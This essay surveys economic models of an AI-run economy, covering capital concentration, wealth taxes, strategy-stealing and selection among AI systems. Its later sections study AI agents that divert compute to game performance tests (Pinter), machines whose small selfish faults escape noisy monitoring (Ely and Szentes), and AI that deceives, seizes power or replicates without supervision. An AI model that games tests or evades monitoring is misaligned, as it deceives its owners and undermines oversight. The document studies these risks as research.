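The case for limits is stronger for goods a country could not do without if trade stopped. People can exit only if they still know how to run farms, power stations and drug factories without outside help. Keeping some of these facilities open would cost money every year, as insurance does, but it would make it harder for a foreign supplier to dictate terms.

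Reserving land and energy for human needs would prevent AI firms from outbidding people for them. Banning foreign landowners would not be enough, because an AI firm could still buy a field's crop for fuel, and the higher crop price would push up rents. The law would have to restrict how owners use the land or how much food they export. In the hectare example, the landlord would give up 4 units of rent, which the tenant would keep. Taxing the rent and giving the tenant a grant could also feed her, while letting the land go to its most profitable use, but the grant would have to keep up with food prices.

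The AI economy might give up very little by leaving room for a slower human one. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Reserving ten times that amount for humans would leave more than 99.8 percent for other purposes. Even so, the AI economy might not respect the reserve, and its security would depend on the state defending it.

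Countries could also agree to slow automation, which would limit the growth gap itself. But each may gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose two countries score 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both automate. If only one automates, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country scores higher by automating, no matter what the other does, so both automate and score 1.

The incentives change if governments think they might lose control of the machines. If that risk cuts the score for automating alone from 4 to 2, each country does better by holding back as long as the other does. Either might still automate if it suspected the other was about to, so the agreement would need inspections.

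Inspectors would probably have to work quickly to catch a country that secretly raised its growth rate from 0.02 to 0.32. It would be 16 percent larger than its rival after six months and 82 percent larger after two years. The country could hardly hide the mines, power stations and factories needed for such growth for two years. Software research is easier to hide, and a country could do much of it before its output rose at all.

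Binder's prediction that some country would allow the robots is hardest to rebut if many countries can build them. The others could refuse to trade with a country that broke the agreement, but they would lose its cheap goods. Their threat would also have to meet Thompson's condition for credibility, that punishing a violation must harm them less than allowing it. And they would have to act early, because a trade ban can seriously damage an economy a tenth of their combined size, but once that economy is ten times their combined size, they need the trade far more than it does.

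## Who ends up owning the capital

A fast-growing AI-run economy is much less dangerous to people who own part of it. A tenant farmer who loses her field to a robot firm could still live well if she held enough of the firm's shares. Whether ordinary people would hold such shares, and could keep them, depends on how wealth accumulates once wages no longer matter much.

### Why saving by the rich has raised wages

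The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because rich people save more than poor people and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

In the past, machines have needed workers. Suppose rich families double the number of machines but the number of workers stays the same. If each machine then earns 60 percent less, because there are too few workers to run them all, the owners' total income falls by a fifth. Workers gain, because firms compete to hire them. Trammell and Patel point out that capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital is a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

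Once machines can run themselves, doubling their number might cut each one's earnings by only a tenth. The owners' income would then rise by 80 percent, and wages would no longer rise as the owners grew richer.

The distribution of wealth at that moment would matter a great deal. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of household-owned public shares, while the bottom half own 1 percent. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which are of little use to automated industry. Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For US incomes it is now 0.42, and the highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to around 0.95, even if everyone then saved the same share of income and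 earned the same return.

Catching up would also be harder. Today a person who inherits nothing can save from wages or start a company, and a poor country can grow quickly by giving its workers better equipment. If AI does the work and founds the companies, the proceeds go to whoever owns the AI. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) warns that without redistribution, people with little saved when the jobs disappear could not support themselves.

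### How saving decides who owns the most

Small differences in saving can then have large effects. Suppose one owner starts with 1 percent of all wealth and reinvests 90 percent of the returns, while everyone else reinvests 50 percent. The others start with 99 times as much wealth, so with continuous compounding the saver matches their combined wealth after ln(99) / (0.4 × return) years.

| | 10% return | 60% return |
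|---|---|---|
| Growth of the saver's wealth per year | 9% | 54% |
| Growth of the others' wealth per year | 5% | 30% |
| Years until they are level | 115 | 19 |
| Others' wealth by then, compared with the start | 312 times | 312 times |

After the same number of years again, the saver owns 99 percent of everything. At a return of 60 percent, close to Binder's estimate for an automated economy, a process that took several generations could happen within one person's lifetime.

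Like the family beside the machine farm, the others still get much richer. Even when the two sides own equal amounts of capital, the others consume five times as much as the saver, but they have lost influence and can no longer easily outbid the saver for land.

In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) showed that the most patient household eventually owns all the capital in a model where households differ in patience and cannot borrow against future wages. If one household will save for a return of 4 percent and another wants 6 percent, both may save at first, but the return falls as capital accumulates. At 5 percent the first household is still saving, while the second spends its savings until it has only its wages to live on, and in a fully automated economy it might not have those.

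Accumulation therefore favours patient owners who reinvest. How much they enjoy their money matters only because enjoying it usually means spending it. A trust that could never spend anything would outgrow even the saver in the example. Trammell and Patel expect more rich families to use trusts that stop their heirs from spending quickly. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. US law generally requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but at a 60 percent return a foundation that did so would still grow by 55 percent.

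Rich owners may also earn higher returns. Private companies, which are mostly closed to small investors, held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel expect this share to keep growing as more of a company's value comes from technology that outsiders find hard to assess. They acknowledge that AI could reverse the trend by making small savings easier to pool.

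### Patience, beliefs and risk

A patient owner can still lose everything by investing badly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that under certain conditions, an investor's long-run survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which each period's events are independent of the last:

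survival index = ln(*β*) − *I*.

Here *β* is how much an investor values enjoyment next year compared with now, and *I* measures how far their beliefs are from the truth. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually sees their share of wealth shrink to nothing.

In a hypothetical market, investors bet on a fair coin. Maria knows the coin is fair and has a *β* of 0.95. Tom has a *β* of 0.96 but thinks heads comes up 55 percent of the time. Maria's index is −0.051 and Tom's is −0.046, so Tom ends up with the wealth even though he is wrong about the coin. If he thought heads came up 60 percent of the time, his index would be −0.061 and Maria would end up with the wealth instead.

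The result requires complete markets, in which people can bet on every event that matters. In incomplete markets, investors with accurate beliefs may lose out. For example, optimists might push share prices so high that a well-informed investor sensibly saves less and spends more, while the optimists keep saving and eventually own the market.

The formula also assumes that the economy does not grow without limit, which describes an industrial explosion poorly. With sustained growth, capital goes to whoever keeps reinvesting, for whatever reason, so people's aversion to uneven consumption matters as well as their impatience. Under Binder's saving rule and his return of 0.59, the wealth of an owner with an impatience of 0.10 and an aversion of 1.5 grows at 0.33 a year. The wealth of a less patient owner, with an impatience of 0.12 but an aversion of 1, grows at 0.47, so the less patient owner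 ends up with most of the capital.

Attitudes to risk matter too. Suppose an investment doubles an owner's money in half of all years and loses 60 percent of it in the other half. The average return is 20 percent a year, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $80. An owner who invests a third of her wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash turns $100 into about $107 over the same two years. She is following the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

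Firms that survive aren't necessarily the ones that serve their owners best, either. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms with other policies can last. Blume and Easley's earlier paper, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), studies firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. If their owners are equally patient, the firms that maximise profits drive out the rest. Yet the economy can remain inefficient, because prices may keep cycling and firms may never settle at the right size.

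### Could returns stay high enough?

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would end up earning all income. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), he argues that this requires either machines that are perfect substitutes for people or capital that accumulates forever. For capital to keep accumulating, each new machine must earn enough to cover its depreciation and make saving worthwhile, however many machines already exist.

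Fast progress makes it harder for capital to keep accumulating, because new machines make old ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, each additional machine must earn at least 33 percent of its cost per year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital earning 70 or 80 percent of income and workers the rest.

Binder's return of 59 percent already allows for wear, so at first it would easily satisfy savers who want 3 percent, although faster obsolescence would lower it. It is much less certain that the return would last. In the example above, total capital has to grow about 600-fold before the saver catches up with everyone else. With Korinek and Suh's figures, growth would stop before that point if land earned 30 percent of income, but not if it earned 10 percent.

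However, an end to growth would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated. Becker's patient household ends up owning the capital in an economy that has stopped growing. But on Albrecht's argument, people without capital would still earn wages. If workers still earned 20 or 30 percent of a much larger total income, most people could live well even if a few families owned all the machines.

### Copying the machines' strategy

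So far the owners in these examples have been people or the trusts they set up. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes conditions under which people could keep up if AI systems with goals of their own came to control some capital. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can follow a similar strategy and gain about as much influence. The influence people gain has to be flexible, so that they can decide later what to use it for.

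If this is right, people who start with 99 percent of the world's capital and have aligned AI advisers should be able to keep about 99 percent. They don't need to understand business, because their advisers can do whatever the unaligned AI does. Christiano wrote the post to state an assumption for use in other arguments, and he accepts that it could fail.

It fails quickly if people consume and the AI does not. If people reinvest half their returns and the AI reinvests everything, a 60 percent return would take the AI from 1 percent of the capital to half in about 15 years. Christiano thought that caring more about the long term might give an AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. That would be true if people put half their wealth in a reserve, reinvested everything it earned, and lived on the other half. The reserve would start about 50 times as large as the AI's capital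 and keep that ratio for as long as nobody withdrew from it.

Every later generation would have to leave the reserve alone. Its owners would also get nothing from it in the meantime except protection for their influence, so part of the human economy would have to behave like the machine farm. Wei Dai added in a comment on the post that even a one-time loss could be serious, because people might decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term.

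Having to check their advisers' decisions also puts people at a disadvantage. If it cut their return from 60 to 50 percent, the AI would own half of all capital in about 46 years, even if both sides reinvested everything. Dai argued that there is a basic conflict between keeping an AI under its owner's control and letting it compete. An adviser that goes along with its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that overrides them, and people cannot copy a plan that is too complicated for them to understand.

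Christiano replied that owners would not have to approve each plan. An owner could tell an adviser to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier safety proposals relied on much narrower instructions, such as arranging a meeting without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano answered that the advisers he had in mind would be trained with the help of even more capable AI, and that what mattered was what the owner would want on reflection.

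Christiano's answer removes much of the delay, but the owner has to trust that the adviser has understood what staying in control means. She may be unable to check this until she tries to overrule the adviser. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Whether people could keep what they own

Copying also fails against an AI that takes property by force or fraud, unless people are willing and able to do the same. Owners also depend on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) criticises economists for often changing a few numbers in their models while assuming that the structure of society stays the same. Secure property is one such assumption. In Becker's model nobody can confiscate the patient household's capital, and in Christiano's argument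 the 99 percent still belongs to people decades later.

Carvalho gives a reason this security might not last. In the past, elites needed other people as workers and soldiers. Governments in industrial countries built pensions, public education and unemployment insurance partly to head off revolution. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, elites would have less to fear from unrest and less reason to pay for an educated public. He sees no reason for them to support a universal basic income. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar argument and adds that labour-replacing AI would also make existing powers more effective and entrenched.

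Carvalho also describes how AI companies could become powerful enough to resist governments. Countries competing for military advantage might exempt these companies from ordinary rules, and they could then buy up industries such as energy and logistics. A company that supplied much of a country's intellectual work could threaten to withdraw it, as workers threaten a national strike. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme.

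Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They point out that governments now let people keep most of what they earn partly to encourage hard work, and that this reason would disappear. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Redistribution might therefore become easier, as long as elections still decided who governed.

Trammell and Patel also question whether political power has to come from being needed at work. People may have power because they can cause damage, and AI could give many more people that ability, for instance by helping them engineer viruses. A population that could make credible threats would be hard to ignore but very dangerous to live among. Trammell and Patel hope that societies can deliberately find a safer way to share power, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit, but they don't say what that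 way would be. They also accept that a robot army could make revolutions easier to suppress.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The rates might have to be very high. In the earlier example, keeping the saver's share constant would take an annual tax of 4 percent of the saver's wealth at a 10 percent return, and 24 percent at a 60 percent return.

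Such a tax would slow growth. In today's rich economies, long-run growth comes mainly from better technology, so a fall in saving makes people poorer without permanently lowering the growth rate, but in an automated economy growth comes from reinvestment. When the saver and the others own equal amounts of capital, total capital grows by 42 percent a year. If a government took 24 percent of the saver's wealth each year and spent it on public services, growth would fall to 30 percent. People might reasonably accept that, since the economy would still double in less than two and a half years.

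Albrecht objects that workers could end up paying the tax during the transition, while they still earn wages. Suppose savers insist on a return of 4 percent after tax. If a government takes half of all income from capital, investments have to earn 8 percent before tax. Firms drop every project that would earn between 4 and 8 percent, so workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more investment the tax discourages. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

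This is a good reason not to impose a very high tax too early. It is less persuasive once machines do nearly all the work, because few wages are left to lose. A government could track labour's share of income and raise the tax as that share fell, although investors who expected this might invest less in advance.

Tax avoidance may be a more lasting problem. Owners can move capital without shipping any machines, by building new ones somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. Trammell and Patel estimate that she would need around a decade to have twice as much in the other country at a 5 percent return, and at most a year at a 100 percent return. Robot factories also don't need a local workforce, so owners could build them in almost any country, or even at sea or in space.

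Today a tax haven cannot grow large because it has few workers, and bigger countries can put pressure on it with little harm to themselves. A 2010 US law threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States, which led Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy. But a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI could detect cheating and make threats of punishment more credible, but they call this hope tenuous.

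Some other taxes would be harder to avoid or do less damage:

- A land tax doesn't slow growth, and nobody can move land abroad. But it cannot raise more than the land earns, which is now a small share of income.
- Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because around half of what people leave is money they had expected to live long enough to spend.
- A flat tax on consumption, paid back equally to everyone, doesn't discourage saving. But an owner who reinvests 90 percent of her returns pays it only on the rest, and her share of the capital keeps growing.
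- A minimum spending rule would attack the cause directly by forcing large owners to consume more. They might evade it by counting research and other investments as spending.

The consumption tax could give everyone a rising income while the economy grew, even as a few owners accumulated most of the capital. That may be enough to prevent poverty, but to stay in control of the economy, people need to own the capital or have some other power over those who do.

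A government could also own all the capital and share out the income. Trammell and Patel note that this would not require central planning, since AI managers could run competing firms on the state's behalf. No private fortune could then outgrow the rest, but every citizen's income would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

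## Models of selection and market discipline among AI systems

Selection favours patient owners in Becker's model, and it could also act on the software that runs their capital. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that such selection would favour dangerous systems. He reasoned that companies and armed forces adopt whatever AI helps them win, and he expected the winning systems to be those that replace people, deceive others and gain power. His argument rests on a more general claim that selection among things that compete and vary usually favours the selfish ones.

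Evolution doesn't require DNA or living cells, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out. Developers already vary their models through training, make many copies of those that do well and retire the rest.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry says in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that he and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely in response to Hendrycks. They compare AI development to domestication. A wild wolf that took food from its rivals could raise more pups, but people fed the dogs that obeyed them, which produced a very different animal. Developers can likewise select AI systems for docility, obedience and lack of aggression. Boudry and Friederich therefore doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish software.

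They accept Hendrycks's conclusion in one case. If superintelligent AI systems went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision, the danger would be grave and hard to reverse. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, notes that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

A feral system might not need to be very clever. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI that can undergo evolution. A summary of it by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

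Domestication also protects mainly the breeder. People have bred dogs to fight, and a company could choose software that obeys it perfectly but harms everyone else. Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. A farmer soon learns which cows kick, but the buyer of an AI system may have little idea what it will do.

### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes study what happens when buyers cannot see quite everything. In their model, machines work for firms that people own, rather than competing with people. People also own the electricity and decide how much each machine gets, but each machine's software determines how much of the machine's output goes into building more machines.

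A machine lasts for one round of production and copies its software onto every machine it builds. The software contains a single number, *h*, which is how many new machines it builds before turning the rest of its output into consumer goods. Suppose a machine with the usual amount of electricity produces 3 units of output and a new machine takes 1 unit. If *h* is 1, the machine replaces itself and leaves 2 units for people, which is the best this economy can do. A copying error that raises *h* to 1.1 leaves 1.9 units. If nobody notices, the number of faulty machines grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, reaching 117 times the original number after 50 rounds.

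Prices can stop this if buyers understand the software perfectly. Competition leaves firms with no profit, so the 2 units of consumer goods just cover the electricity bill. If nobody will pay anything for a machine whose *h* is above 1, a firm with a faulty machine would earn 1.9 units from consumer goods and nothing from the new machines, but would still owe 2 units for electricity. It would do better to unplug the machine. A few faulty machines therefore cannot take over, which makes the efficient economy evolutionarily stable.

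Transparency makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. If all machines sold for the same price, firms would be just as willing to run the faulty ones, which would spread even though everyone could see their faults.

If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, faulty machines get as much electricity as the others and outnumber them. The supply of electricity is fixed, so each machine's share shrinks as the number of machines grows. In the only stable outcome, every machine has just enough electricity to build its own replacement. People own all the machines and all the electricity, but both are worthless because they provide nothing for anyone to consume.

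Ely and Szentes consider a third case the most realistic, in which buyers get a noisy reading of how many machines each machine has built and can base the price on it. The paper's main result is that unless the reading is perfect, the efficient economy is unstable, and in the only stable equilibrium people again consume nothing. The first welfare theorem does not rule this out, because buyers cannot set separate prices for machines they cannot distinguish.

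To see why, suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily rarer than smaller ones. An efficient machine then gives a reading between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers treat anything in that range as normal, so they detect a faulty machine only when its reading is above 1.1. The table shows what happens if buyers scrap everything that a detected machine has built.

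| Extra machines built | Chance of detection | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 |

Halving the fault halves the machine's advantage, since it builds half as many extra copies. But it also cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, because the fault is now detected only if the error is very close to the maximum, and such errors are especially rare. Large faults therefore die out, while small enough ones always spread.

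In general, a faulty machine leaves at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

surviving copies, where *a* is the largest possible error and *G* is the probability that the error is below a given value. As *h* rises from 1, the first factor starts growing at a rate of 1. The second factor falls at a rate equal to the probability density of errors at the limit *a*, which is zero. The advantage wins.

Ely and Szentes get that zero by assuming that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as errors approach their maximum size. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a 1 percent fault would have a 5 percent chance of detection, and a fault half that size would have half that chance. Faulty machines would then lose more copies to scrapping than they gained, and the proof would fail.

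The theorem also covers only whether faulty machines spread, not how quickly. In the table, a fault of about 1 percent does best. If one machine in a million had it, the faulty machines would need about 2,800 rounds to become as numerous as the efficient ones. With readings ten times as accurate, the most successful fault would need about 276,000 rounds. Better monitoring may not prevent the catastrophe in theory, but it could delay it for longer than anyone needs to plan for.

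Real buyers, unlike those in the model, could also compare thousands of machines running the same software, which would expose a fault too small to show up in any one reading. More importantly, a firm could wipe each new machine and install a trusted original, so that errors never accumulated. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that nobody can change the software. That assumption poorly describes how companies now deploy AI, but it better fits the use of AI to help train new AI, because developers have no trusted original of a system that does not exist yet.

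### An agent that chases its own score

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models AI agents that start with slightly wrong goals and asks whether market prices can keep them working. The model does not include copying.

A software company owns an amount *A* of computing capacity and lets an AI agent decide how to use it. The agent can write software that customers will pay for. It can also divert an amount *b* to passing performance tests without delivering anything useful. It chooses *b* to maximise

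*m* × profit(*A* − *b*) + *ψ* ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

The first part is the profit the company expects to keep, where *m* allows for the risk of a disaster that destroys some of it. The second part is the test score. A higher *ψ* means the agent cares more about the score, and *b*₀ determines how soon further cheating stops adding much to the score. The owner knows all this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity.

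Prices restrain the agent through the labour market. If agents everywhere divert capacity, companies have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers and wages fall. Cheaper engineers make the remaining useful capacity more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return capacity to useful work. With the values in Pinter's main example, halving the useful capacity raises the profit from one more unit of it by 74 percent. But 59 points of that would occur even at fixed wages, because useful capacity had become scarcer, so the fall in wages adds only 15 points.

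This discipline can be enough to stop an agent with a misaligned objective from cheating. If its *ψ* is small, the agent diverts nothing, because even the first bit of cheating would cost more in profit than it added to the score.

Common risk has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that a disaster affecting every company becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total. Such a disaster wipes out profits but does not affect the test scores, so an agent that expects others to divert a lot has less reason to earn profits and diverts more itself. Pinter cites a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of how agents can harm outsiders.

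This can produce two very different outcomes with the same companies and agents. In Pinter's example, a disaster destroys 99 percent of everyone's income.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity that agents divert | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |

Agents divert little if they expect little diversion and a lot if they expect a lot. There is also an equilibrium at 35 percent, but a small change in expectations would move the economy away from it. If agents cared roughly 18 percent more about their scores, the good, low-diversion outcome would suddenly disappear, leaving only the high-diversion one.

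Pinter chose these values to show that two outcomes are possible, and even the better one would be terrifying to live with. To get more realistic values, Pinter asked four language models to assess a population of 10,000 software companies over one year. Their twelve central assessments imply that agents divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity and that the probability of disaster is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. None of them produces a second equilibrium. But these assessments are guesses, and the guesses about diversion largely determine the answer. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which put the probability of disaster at about 68 and 83 percent.

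The feedback from risk also requires the agent's score to keep its value after a disaster. If a disaster reduced the score's value as much as it reduced profits, expecting one would not tempt an agent to divert more, though diversion would still make disasters more likely.

### Too much AI capacity, or too little

An owner who buys computing capacity counts the extra profit but ignores what happens when every other owner does the same. Together they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and weakens the discipline on agents. Total diversion and the risk of disaster both rise. Owners in a one-industry economy therefore invest too much unless the feedback from risk is very strong. In one of Pinter's examples, people would be best off with 14 percent less capacity than the market provides.

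A second industry can reverse this. Suppose consumers want products that combine software with devices. If device makers install more AI, they make more devices, and software becomes scarce by comparison. Its price rises, so agents at software companies have more reason to do useful work. The device makers don't receive this benefit and may invest too little.

In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61 percent of capacity in one industry and 0.25 percent in the other. An extra unit of capacity raises total diversion by 0.63 units in the high-diversion industry but lowers it by 0.02 units in the low-diversion one. This reduction is small and requires consumers to want both goods. If they could easily make do with more devices and less software, there would be no case for the extra investment.

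A government could charge companies for each unit of AI capacity they install and return the money to households. In the example, charging the badly behaved industry makes people better off, and charging the other makes them worse off. A uniform charge has both effects, but the benefit outweighs the harm. It also raised welfare in all 27 variations of the example that Pinter tried. The gain is modest. A uniform charge of a tenth of the average cost of adding capacity would be worth as much to households as 0.047 percent more consumption. Different rates for each industry would do better in principle, but a government would need to know where agents were doing the cheating that owners cannot control.

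Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for useless work. Each company's agents then divert less. But when every company does this, output and wages rise, and higher wages make useful work less profitable again. Companies would buy slightly too much verification if there were no risk of disaster, but with that risk they may buy too much or too little.

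Moving money from capacity to verification has a clearer benefit. In the one-industry model, a small shift lowers the risk because agents divert less, and useful output stays about the same because their better behaviour makes up for the smaller capacity. On this argument, a regulator would do better by pushing companies to check the AI they already have before buying more than by only asking for more checking.

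In practice, many companies may rent their agents from the same provider. A system that controlled all these agents would take into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which makes cheating more attractive, but also endangers all its clients' profits, which discourages it. Pinter shows that either effect can be larger, so concentration among AI providers could lessen or worsen diversion.

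Agents are harder to discipline in an economy with few workers, because the discipline comes partly from falling wages. In a version of the model with constant returns to scale, halving useful capacity multiplies the return on the remaining capacity by 2 to the power of the labour share. The return rises by 52 percent with a labour share of 60 percent, by less than 4 percent with a labour share of 5 percent, and not at all without labour.

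Automation also has the opposite effect, at least at first. When Pinter lowers the labour share from 65 to 55 percent, the share of capacity that agents divert falls from 11.4 to 6.6 percent, because useful work by AI then earns more. But an economy run entirely by AI would need another source of discipline. Land or energy might provide it, since their prices would fall if agents stopped using them productively.

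Pinter also assumes that the agents care about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore wages, prices and everything else in the model.

### Helping people as insurance

An AI system that depended on people might serve them without caring about them or their profits. The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly for this reason. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when natural selection would lead machines to do so.

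Even when AI systems depend on people, selection favours helping people only if they give something extra to the systems that helped. Suppose one family of AI systems spends some of its resources on public health. People become healthier and can support more AI, but that benefits every system, including rivals that contributed nothing. The helpful family falls behind because it has spent resources and its rivals have not.

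People can help AI systems by repairing them. Lo and Zhao call a family of systems that share software and infrastructure a lineage. A bug or power failure can stop a whole lineage at once, which can mean a large number of systems. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at the same time on one mathematical problem. If people prefer to restore systems that have helped them, helping people works like insurance for a lineage. It takes a few resources in normal times and makes restoration more likely after a failure.

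Suppose that helping costs a system 10 percent of its resources, which it would otherwise use to multiply. A lineage goes through 19 normal generations, each a cycle of training and deployment, and then a failure. People restore every system that was helping and no others. The table sets the size of an entirely selfish lineage just before the failure at 100.

| Share of systems that help | Size before the failure | Size after the failure |
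|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 62 | 15 |
| 50% | 38 | 19 |
| 100% | 14 | 14 |

The selfish lineage grows fastest at first and then dies out. Over many failures, the lineage in which half the systems help outgrows the others. No system has to reason about insurance or care about people for this to happen.

If people offer only repairs, the share of helpful systems that selection favours is

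*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*R*/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, with a maximum of one. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each generation and *c* is the cost of helping. People restore a helpful system with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. *R* is the lineage's ability to restore its own systems, divided by people's ability to do so.

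With *p* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.10, the first term gives the 50 percent in the table. If people judge correctly 90 percent of the time, the second term subtracts 12 percentage points, because some selfish systems get repaired without helping. If the lineage can restore itself a fifth as well as people can, the third term subtracts another 24 points. Selection then favours helping in 14 percent of systems.

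The formula implies that even if AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, selection favours helping only if people judge correctly more than 74 percent of the time. Selection stops favouring help once *R* reaches 53 percent, even if people judge perfectly. Lowering the probability of failure to 2 percent raises the required accuracy to 86 percent and reduces the limit on *R* to 20 percent. Selection would thus favour help under fewer conditions if AI were more reliable.

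People can avoid this problem by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times. If people judge perfectly which systems are helpful, and helping uses 10 percent of a system's resources, a 10 percent bonus makes helping the better strategy in every generation, and selection favours a lineage that always helps. At 90 percent accuracy, the bonus has to be 12.5 percent, because some bonuses go to selfish systems. Customers do much the same thing when they pay only for good work. Payment is a more ordinary reason for AI to serve people than the prospect of a disaster, but it works only while people have enough to pay with.

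### How autonomy removes the reason to help

A lineage could use its resources for its own backups instead of for helping people. Suppose people's repairs let each helpful system produce one successor after a failure. If helping takes 10 percent of a system's resources, it yields 10 units of repair per unit of resources. Selection still favours helping if backups yield 9 units, but if they yield 11, it favours backups and helping stops completely. Lo and Zhao find no gradual decline, so a modest improvement in backup technology could end cooperation that had looked secure for many generations.

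Growth alone can have the same effect. Suppose people can do enough repair work for a million systems, and AI systems can restore half their own number without help. As the AI population grows, people's repair work is spread over more systems. Once there are more than about 1.05 million systems, *R* passes the 53 percent limit, even though no system has become better at looking after itself. If the AI population can keep growing without people, it eventually passes this point permanently.

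People may also stop judging AI systems carefully. Judging takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, those who leave it to others do better. Lo and Zhao show that careful judges then die out. Judges can survive only if they keep some of the benefit for themselves and there are enough of them to begin with.

The model's biology is hard to take literally, because it assumes that people inherit careful judgement. A government could pay inspectors from taxes, so everyone would share the cost. Free-riding would then be a problem between governments, as it is in agreements to slow automation.

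Even when selection favours some help to humans, it may favour too little. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful systems make the human population grow, that selfish ones make it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common. They ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with AI that could partly restore itself. In 52 percent of them, the human population grew enough within ten human generations to make AI reliably helpful. In one of the others, few failures happened by chance early on, so AI multiplied before people could become important to it, and the human population dwindled towards zero.

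If AI cannot restore itself at all, that ending cannot occur in the model. AI may still harm people, but as the number of people falls, they do less repair work, the next failure reduces the AI population more, and the human population recovers.

The insurance result also depends on systems in a lineage acting independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all did the same thing in each generation, no mixture would protect the lineage, and selection would favour helping either always or never. With the values used above and perfect judgement, it would favour always helping only if *R* was below about 16 percent, whereas with independent action it favours some helping up to 53 percent. Copies of one model often behave alike, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

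### Assumptions behind the disagreement

Monitoring fails in Ely and Szentes's model even when it is nearly perfect, while in Lo and Zhao's example it can work even if people are wrong a quarter of the time. This is because the models allow different kinds of selfishness. Ely and Szentes's machines can be just 0.1 percent too selfish, which buyers almost never notice. Lo and Zhao's systems either help or do not, and people judge each of them. If one more system in a hundred stops helping, the lineage loses the repairs that system would have earned, so even small faults are penalised in proportion to their size.

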